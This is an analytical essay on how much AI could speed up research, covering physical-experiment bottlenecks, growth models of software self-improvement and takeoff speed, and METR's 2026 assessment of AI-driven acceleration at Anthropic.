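AutomatedCorp represents an AI company whose researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one. NormalCorp has a year to work and SlowCorp has a week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They see no reason why more labour would stop helping at exactly the level people provide today. They therefore expect AutomatedCorp to outpace NormalCorp by at least a similar factor, and their best guess is about 20.

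AutomatedCorp's staff are all as good as the world's best researchers. In one calendar year they do 10 million years of work, 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp's staff. If the guess is right, that work would produce about 20 years of progress in algorithms.

Readers objected that SlowCorp couldn't complete a normal training run in a week however many chips it had, because part of each run has to happen in sequence. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this, but that is hard to do when judging by intuition. Another reader pointed out that AI companies have adapted their methods to the staff and chips they have. A company that had always had few researchers and many chips would have learned to automate more of its experiments, so it would do better than SlowCorp. If so, the comparison exaggerates the value of labour.

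A third objection was that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, so a tenfold speedup seemed more likely than a twentyfold one. One respondent estimated the effect by raising the number of workers to the power of 0.4, which they described as about the harshest penalty for parallel work they had heard of. Even then, having 50 times as many workers would help as much as making them all five times faster, on top of the 50-fold speed they already have.

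A deeper problem is that the production function is symmetrical only when ρ is 0. With equal weights and ρ at 0, cutting labour to 1/250 would slow research about 16-fold, and multiplying it by 250 would speed it up by the same factor. If ρ is −0.2 instead, the same cut would slow research 33-fold, but the same increase would speed it up less than eightfold. So even if SlowCorp would achieve very little, AutomatedCorp might not see a similarly large gain.

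Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate part of this. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as many chips. Speeding up to human pace would help the aliens enormously, yet they could use the same argument about diminishing returns to conclude that it wouldn't. This reply works if labour is still scarce compared with computing, as it is for the aliens. The companies already spend more on computing than on researchers, which suggests that labour may not be scarce for them.

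## Research that needs physical experiments

AI companies run their experiments on chips, and a better algorithm can reduce the computing each one needs. Many other sciences have no such shortcut, because chemists have to wait for reactions, biologists for cells to divide, and engineers for factories. The bacterium *E. coli* needs about 20 minutes to divide under ideal conditions. To a mind thinking a million times faster than a person, those 20 minutes would feel like 38 years, and a three-month drug trial would feel like 250,000 years.

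### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. His argument became known as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ S)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that can go faster, and S is the factor by which that work speeds up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to science. If AI did 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy thinks AI would mostly not speed up work such as laboratory experiments, building a factory to test an invention at scale, and certifying that aircraft are safe.

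If 10% of a project's time is waiting that nothing can shorten, thinking a hundred times faster would make the project 9.2 times faster, and infinitely fast thought would make it ten times faster. A millionfold speedup requires the waiting to be less than one millionth of the project's original length, or about 32 seconds for a project that used to take a year.

The formula describes a single project, but a field can run many at once. With a million times as many laboratories, biologists could test a million times as many ideas each year. But if every experiment takes three months and depends on the result of the one before, the field can complete only four rounds a year, however many laboratories it has. Building them also takes time. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994, switched it on in 2008 and announced the discovery of the Higgs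 boson in 2012.

### A three-year project in biology

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, worked through a hypothetical project about as long as a PhD. It has 24 months of thinking, reading and writing, nine months of laboratory work that automation could speed up, and three months of biological processes that it could not. From speedups reported in 16 publications, they estimated that advanced AI might make the thinking 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster. The last two rows of the table extend their calculation:

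| Scenario | Months | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, laboratory unchanged | 12.2 | 3 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, laboratory 25 times faster | 3.6 | 10 |
| Thinking a million times faster, laboratory 25 times faster | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| Everything instant except the biology | 3 | 12 |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, making it another 10,000 times faster saves about a week.

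Even the 25-fold figure for laboratory work may be too high, because some of the reported gains came from running experiments in parallel. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a chemist who needed half a day for each. It handled 16 samples at once, which helps little when one experiment depends on the result of another. Hebenstreit and colleagues showed their estimates to eight senior biomedical researchers. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought that estimate was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same of the estimate for carrying experiments out. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time.

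Some delays come from institutions rather than biology. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds legal agreements between universities, permission to use protected genetic data, and visas for foreign trainees. Institutions could choose to shorten all of these, and the researchers in the survey found large speedups more plausible for paperwork than for experiments. But a millionfold speedup would leave almost no time for people to be involved. A three-year project that needed just one day-long approval could go at most about 1,100 times faster.

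AI already seems to be shifting research delays towards the laboratory. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

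Mathematicians have much less to wait for, because a computer can check a formal proof without a laboratory. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields may speed up most at first, and that other fields will follow at rates that depend on how well they can remove delays in testing.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with the company's model Claude. It estimates that AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16, with laboratory work holding back biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, the limit would be 16 if about 6% of the work stayed as slow as it is now.

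### Drexler's faster tests

Drexler expected experiments to slow AI engineers less than people might think, for two reasons. Assemblers would build parts with every atom in a known place, so engineers could predict how the parts would behave and would need fewer tests. Nanomachines could also run the remaining tests quickly and in huge numbers.

The second reason follows from the scaling rule that makes his computers so powerful. Under this rule, a mechanism 100 nanometres across completes its cycle a million times faster than one ten centimetres across, so an endurance test that takes a year on the larger mechanism would take 32 seconds on the smaller one. Tests of machines this small could keep up with a mind a million times faster than a person's.

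But the argument assumes that the AI engineers already have assemblers. They would have to invent the first one using today's slow microscopes. They would also need calculations reliable enough to replace tests, but the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulations of its germanium tool gave conflicting results.

Assemblers also would not speed up every kind of test. If engineers designed a nanomachine to prevent heart disease for thirty years, they could check its moving parts in seconds, but they would still need to find out how it affected people over that time.

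Trammell allows that factories could change in a similar way. An accurate enough simulation of a production line would let engineers test many improvements in parallel. Once they had better robots, they might also redesign and rebuild the whole factory much faster.

### Thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, answer the objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website. They accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from three hours to an hour and twelve minutes, but no vehicle can cut it to less than an hour.

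They argue that research differs from shopping because better thinking can reduce the time spent on tests. A good enough reasoner may realise that existing observations contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests in parallel instead of one careful test, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It may also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers already do some of this when tests are expensive. Programmers can release software and fix it later, but the builders of a space probe spend years getting it right and fit as many experiments into it as they can.

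Some recent results support them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two drugs, and the company's AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of the AI's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. A laboratory with that hit rate would need far fewer tests to find a treatment, though five drugs are too few to establish the rate.

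Co-Scientist also took two days to suggest how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics, a question José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had worked on for most of a decade. Co-Scientist had no access to their unpublished answer but ranked it first of five explanations. The suggestion could have saved them years if they had received it at the start, but they would still have needed experiments to test it.

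Yudkowsky and Soares also write that Einstein's general relativity went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse, and that the wait did not really hold up science. But Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, only three and a half years before the eclipse. The eight-year figure fits his 1911 calculation, which gave about half the correct bending. He corrected it without any new measurement of starlight, which supports their argument better than the example they give.

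The finished theory also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers had good reason to accept it before the eclipse. Einstein could do without new data because astronomers had already measured the oddity, which took more than a century of observations. A fast AI can also work from existing data wherever scientists have collected more than they have understood, but it has to wait for any measurement it needs that nobody has made yet.

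### What the genome project shows

Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA. They present it as a case of researchers noticing and removing their own bottlenecks. The project was supposed to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished early and under budget. They write that most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment.

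*International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) is the official account from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American part of the work. The project began in 1990 with a deadline at the end of 2005, and it finished two and a half years early at a cost of $2.7 billion. It therefore went 1.2 times as fast as planned.

Comparing the project's later pace with its earlier pace gives a larger figure. In June 2000 the researchers had a rough draft covering 90% of the regions that contain genes, but only 28% of that draft, or about 25% of those regions, met the final standard of accuracy. By April 2003, 99% of the regions met it. The finished share grew by about 2.6 percentage points a year in the first decade and by about 26 a year afterwards, a tenfold increase. Part of that increase came from having the draft to work from.

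Better thinking was only one of the causes. The project also had twenty sequencing centres in six countries and, from 1998, a commercial rival in Craig Venter's company Celera Genomics. The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* describes Celera's parallel effort. Researchers still could not close nearly 400 gaps, because the machines of 2003 could not reliably read those stretches of DNA. Scientists closed almost all of them only in 2022, with machines that read much longer pieces.

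Progress after the project is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. The cost of reading one human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in the late 2010s. A laboratory can now do it in about a day, more than 4,000 times faster than the project did, although it has the finished sequence as a guide. So researchers can speed up a slow measurement this much, but they needed around twenty years to invent, build and test several generations of machines.

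The genome example therefore supports the claim that clever researchers can reduce the time they spend waiting, but not a speedup of thousands of times within a year, let alone a million. Reading DNA also does not require anything to grow or age, whereas a study of how a gene affects a mouse over its lifetime still has to last that long.

### Years of progress in physical technology

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a way to measure how much all this matters. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years or so, those fields would make in each calendar year.

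Cotra describes three kinds of answer. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first improve itself through software for some months, while physical technology changes little. They expect it then to take only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Those who expect a slow takeoff think the feedback loop also has to include physical work such as making chips, so it will build up more gradually. They still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all. They think AI may speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

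Even the fast forecasts usually fall short of a million years of progress in one year. Two centuries of progress in two days would be a rate of 36,500 years per year, while a million would require a century every 53 minutes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects a much smaller speedup in biology and medicine. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes his estimate that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research into five to ten, about a tenfold speedup.

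Cotra thinks disagreement about this number explains much of the wider argument over AI risk. If physical technology advances by centuries in six months, a country with a six-month lead in AI could gain weapons centuries ahead of its rivals'. The lead would matter much less if physical technology advanced by only one year in that time.

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho argue that hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be to build things like nanotechnology or starships. They find it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates its own research, but the claim that it would then build such things in a couple of years also depends on how hard they are to build. They propose that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what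 machines they control, and then estimate how long the work would take.

The only public example they know of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks. If laboratories could double every three weeks, a field would have a million times as many in about 14 months. That would remove much of the queue for equipment, but it wouldn't make cells divide any faster.

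Denain and Ho answer the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates by citing successful predictions, though they admit that they hand-picked them. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. But his equation couldn't be used to predict when anyone would build such a rocket, and Hanson saw the same weakness in Drexler's work. Estimating the time, the third step of Denain and Ho's proposal, is therefore the hardest.

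Another objection is that nobody can predict what a far more intelligent AI would do. Denain and Ho suggest first considering a billion AI workers who are only as good as the best human experts. If those workers could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If not, smarter ones might still find a way, but anyone who expects them to would have to say which experiment they could skip or speed up.

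## How fast AI could improve itself

An AI company can have its AI researchers improve the software they run on. If they halve the computing they need to do the same work, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for the next improvement. Progress keeps accelerating if each improvement comes sooner than the last, but the initial speedup fades if each takes longer.

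### The growth equation

Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth of A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is the parallel penalty, and β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is above 0 and the number of researchers stays the same, technology grows by a smaller percentage each year. Jones attributed past steady growth to the rising number of researchers.

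For AI research, A can stand for the efficiency of the software. AI labour is then the available computing, C, multiplied by that efficiency. Replacing L with C × A gives:

growth of A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives this form, which several recent models share. If the stock of chips is fixed, C^λ is just another constant, and the exponent on A decides how the loop behaves. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings, and if the first takes three months, the equation gives these times:

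| Exponent on A | Length of the 20th doubling | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 181 years | 617 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6.6 days | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 | 3 hours | 10 months |

If the exponent is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows exponentially. Above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With an exponent of 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about 23 months, but modellers expect something the equation leaves out to prevent that.

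Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure the same balance differently in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In Jones's terms, r equals λ ÷ β. Ord, however, uses r for the exponent on A. Both numbers equal 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and Eth and Davidson's r is 3.

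They illustrate the tipping point with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and a millionfold gain would take about 1,100 years. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the millionfold gain arrives just before the end of the eighth month, when the formula gives an infinite gain.

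Self-improvement that slows down can still produce large gains. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times better within a year.

To find out which case is realistic, Eth and Davidson used Epoch AI's estimates of how much past research effort had achieved. For image recognition, Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson allowed for gains in capability as well as efficiency and settled on 1 to 4 for AI software. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed supply of chips, because much of the past progress came while researchers had more and more computing for experiments. That range includes values above and below 1, so the loop may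 either speed up or slow down.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045. In his example, as Ord retells it, AIs take over the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Twenty doublings take just under four years, the last of them about two minutes, and make computers a million times faster.

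Each doubling takes the AIs the same two years of thought, so all 20 doublings take 40 serial years. The AIs would get a million serial years only if the machines then ran for another calendar year.

Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. In the chip industry, the research effort behind each doubling rose about 18-fold over four decades, or roughly 15% per doubling. With the same increase, the AIs would still reach a millionfold speed in about 4.7 years. A minimum length for each doubling can make far more difference:

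| Shortest possible doubling | Time to a millionfold speed |
|---|---|
| No minimum | just under 4 years |
| One day | 4 years and 9 days |
| One month | 5.1 years |
| One year | 21 years |

If each doubling takes at least one month, the first five take 46.5 months in total and the other fifteen take one month each. In the last of those months, the AIs have time for almost 44,000 serial years of thought, but the research needs only two, so they spend the rest of the month waiting for the chips to be made.

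### How long one turn of the loop takes

In the growth equation, every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a model can't help with research until its developer has finished training it. Ord therefore replaced the smooth equation with a series of steps, each with its own generation time, and proved exactly which series of this kind can reach infinity by a finite date.

AI's efficiency can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit. Solomonoff's doublings meet both conditions. Generation times of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on fail the first, because their sum grows without limit even though they shrink towards zero. If there is any minimum generation time, a finite period contains only finitely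 many generations, so efficiency stays finite however much each one adds.

Models based on the smooth equation treated faster-than-exponential growth as growth towards infinity. According to Ord's result, growth can stay faster than exponential indefinitely without ever reaching infinity, and he thinks this outcome is more likely.

But a million is much easier to reach than infinity. Suppose that every generation doubles efficiency, and that the generation times are two years divided by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Efficiency would never become infinite in a finite time, but it would reach a million in 7.2 years. Generation times could even stay fixed if the gains grew quickly enough. If each generation added the square of its efficiency to its efficiency, the total would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million. At three months per generation, that takes 15 months. But the last generation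 would have to be 1,800 times as efficient as the one before it, and nobody has proposed a way to do that. So Ord's theorem doesn't rule out a millionfold gain within a year, but anyone who expects one has to explain how generations could get short enough, or how one model could be so much better than the last.

The minimum length of a generation depends on what the AIs are improving. Ord estimates decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for a better way to train a model, and seconds for a better scaffold, the ordinary program that runs a model as an agent. Rewriting the scaffold is the fastest of these but probably improves the AIs least, because an agent that rewrites only its own scaffold will soon run out of useful changes.

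Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, though they think this may be too high. If the estimate is right, extra effort produces larger gains in chip research than in AI software research. But manufacturing slows the chip loop, because AIs that design a better chip still have to wait for a factory to make it, and may have to wait for someone to build the factory.

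The longest training runs occupy large data centres for several months. Eth and Davidson note that a developer can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. For example, if algorithms become 30 times more efficient, the developer could cut a two-month run to twenty days and still train with ten times as much effective compute. If every run is a little shorter than the last, they argue, the need to retrain would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

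Developers could perhaps make training runs ten times faster, but hardly a million times. A two-month run would have to finish in about five seconds. Training adjusts the model through a series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. If each update took five thousandths of a second, the minimum delay that Epoch AI found for a single step of a running model, about a thousand updates would fit in that time. OpenAI used more than 90,000 to train GPT-3. To go faster, developers would need a way to improve a model without retraining it.

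Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth speeds up. Once they can fall no further, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the technology nears some limit. He doesn't think a minimum generation time would make the process safe. Even if AI only made progress a steady ten times faster, society would have one year to adapt to a decade's worth of change.

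The development cycle also limits the speed in another model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much an advance in AI raises research productivity with how much harder it makes the next advance. If the ratio of the two is above 1, a lab's small lead grows with each development cycle, but it can multiply by at most this ratio per cycle, however much research the lab does. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month cycle, the lead can at most quadruple in a year. As researchers use up what their methods can offer, the ratio falls below 1 and the lead stops growing, unless a breakthrough makes further gains possible.

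In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from broad competence to far greater ability in less than six months. In a scenario without the feedback loop, this takes 72 years, or 160 times as long. Nobody has measured how strong the feedback is, so he chose a value to illustrate what the model can do.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell from early results where such a process was heading. Ord describes a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the total gain would pass a millionfold in the 21st month, though it would never become infinite. Three months of data aren't enough to tell whether the pattern will continue. How large a gain looks also depends on the measure. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a millionfold improvement in a program's odds against a given opponent equals a gain of 2,400 rating points. Ord suggests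 that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to interpret.

### Three years of progress in one, or ten

Forethought published the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the software loop, a model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. It begins when a company has the AI workforce from Forethought's scenario, with 900 times the research labour. The chips stay fixed from then on. The model has four uncertain inputs:

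| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, adjusted for fixed computing | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left before software reaches its limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each time software doubles, the model uses r and the labour exponent to calculate how long the next doubling will take. It then lowers r slightly, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges, and measured how much progress each run made.

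Davidson and Houlden measured their results in years of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. They put the chance of fitting more than three such years into one at about 60%, and the chance of fitting more than ten at about 20%. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months were about 40% and 10%. They assume that better software produced only half of recent progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

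Software had recently been doubling every three months, by their estimate. They count software as having doubled when it becomes as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. With the middle values, an eightfold speedup makes the first doubling take 11 days, and after about six months the workforce is worth a million times what it was at the start. Research is then about ten times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, compared with eight times at the start. With a labour exponent of 0.3, a million times the labour would normally make research 63 times as fast, but by then ideas have become harder to find by almost as much. After a full year, the company has made a little over four years of AI progress.

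At the other extreme, if all four inputs take their highest values at once, the company gets through about 15 years of AI progress in two weeks. The shortest doublings take less than a second, which is too short to train or test anything. The basic model produces these unrealistically fast runs because it has no minimum generation time. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version, again with no minimum, in which the company has to use some of its gains to shorten training runs. This changed the probabilities by only a percentage point or two.

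A version in which AI takes over research gradually gave a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year. That version started earlier, with more room for improvement and a higher r.

### How much of the model is guesswork

The inputs matter more than the mathematics, and the evidence for them is thin. To estimate r, Davidson and Houlden started with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because better training makes AI more capable as well as more efficient, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because the company would have no new chips for experiments, then to 1.7 because it could no longer look for easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because people will have used up the easy ideas by then. An error of a fifth in any of these steps could put r below 1, and progress would then slow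 from the start.

The limit on software is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to replace researchers will need 10²⁸ FLOP of training, against 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. On that assumption, AI training would have to become about 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning, or between 100 and a million times given the uncertainty. They also list ways software could do better than the brain. For example, a person doesn't live long enough to make full use of 10¹⁴ synapses, and more training data for a brain of that size might add a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and fundamentally better learning methods 3 to 30.

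The high ends of their estimates multiply to 14 orders of magnitude, which they thought was too much, so they reduced it to ten. They give reasons to expect better learning methods than the brain's. For example, evolution searches blindly, and the brain's method has to fit in the human genome. But they admit that the size of the gain is hard to know, and they give no reason why it couldn't be a factor of 3,000 instead of 30. Davidson later reran the model with the upper limit six orders of magnitude higher. This barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year, but it raised the chance of ten years of progress in one by about ten percentage points.

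Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers. They also assume that compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily, so a compute bottleneck never caps the pace of progress. But they leave out growth in the number of chips, which would add to the progress.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast falls far short of a million years of progress in one. In their model, each year of AI progress corresponds to one order of magnitude of effective compute, so the software limit allows at most 16 years of progress in total. At a rate of a million years per year, the company would reach that limit in about eight minutes. A million years of progress would require effective compute to grow by a million orders of magnitude. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, a number with only 80 orders of magnitude.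 They think that even 30 years of progress in one would probably require a new paradigm in which AI improves without such large gains in effective compute. A new paradigm could break the link between progress and effective compute, but nobody can estimate from past trends how far it would do so.

On the first day of the scenario, the company's AI would supply labour at a rate of close to a million researcher-years per year.

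### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that today's feedback probably isn't yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that it is getting closer.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They also estimated that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 4.5 points make AI useful enough to at least double research effort, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point.

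Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Even if it were correct and the whole gain had come in that period, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%, about half of what the loop requires.

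This conclusion is fragile. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that all software improvements together produce a tenfold gain a year. If Ho is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the engineers' figure would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

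The calculation can't settle the question, so they also weigh other evidence. AI is getting better at research decisions as well as coding, which points towards acceleration. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with its researchers' choices. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI has also shifted computing towards AI coding, which suggests that it finds the work valuable.

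Several things could slow AI's self-improvement. Computing power could be a bottleneck, and AI agents tend to run out of improvements, as they did on NanoGPT. Some of the gains from better data, such as those from filtering out poor text, may be available only once. Money could also run short if the economy doesn't grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments. The public may object too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

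Cunningham and colleagues think short spurts of growth are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. If two parts of a training run each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, the whole run can never become more than twice as efficient. Some parts are also close to their limits. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed.

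AI's progress may also accelerate in some abilities but not others. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these areas in the near term than across all abilities. AI could then improve quickly in these areas while making much slower progress at judging which research is worth doing, or at work whose results take months to appear. A narrow system might still discover something that helps in every area, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

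## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let outside evaluators study its internal records between August and October 2026. The evaluators concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. To produce that speedup, AI probably had to make the company's researchers several times faster, perhaps ten times. But AI agents got poor results when other groups left them to do research on their own.

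### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

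Most of the team judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

The evidence METR could publish relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR charted unreleased models alongside public ones, dating each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

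*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts by a LessWrong user, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, then climbing twice as fast means squaring the factor by which effective compute grows each year. A company that used to increase its effective compute tenfold a year would now be increasing it 100-fold.

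The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Across these alternatives, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

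Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single jump when Claude Mythos arrived could explain the data from public models alone. The newer models make that less likely, though a jump may still be part of the explanation. dprkay found that the chart also fits a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look bigger than it was.

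### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier rate.

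Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much to credit AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI's help, the researcher said, they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

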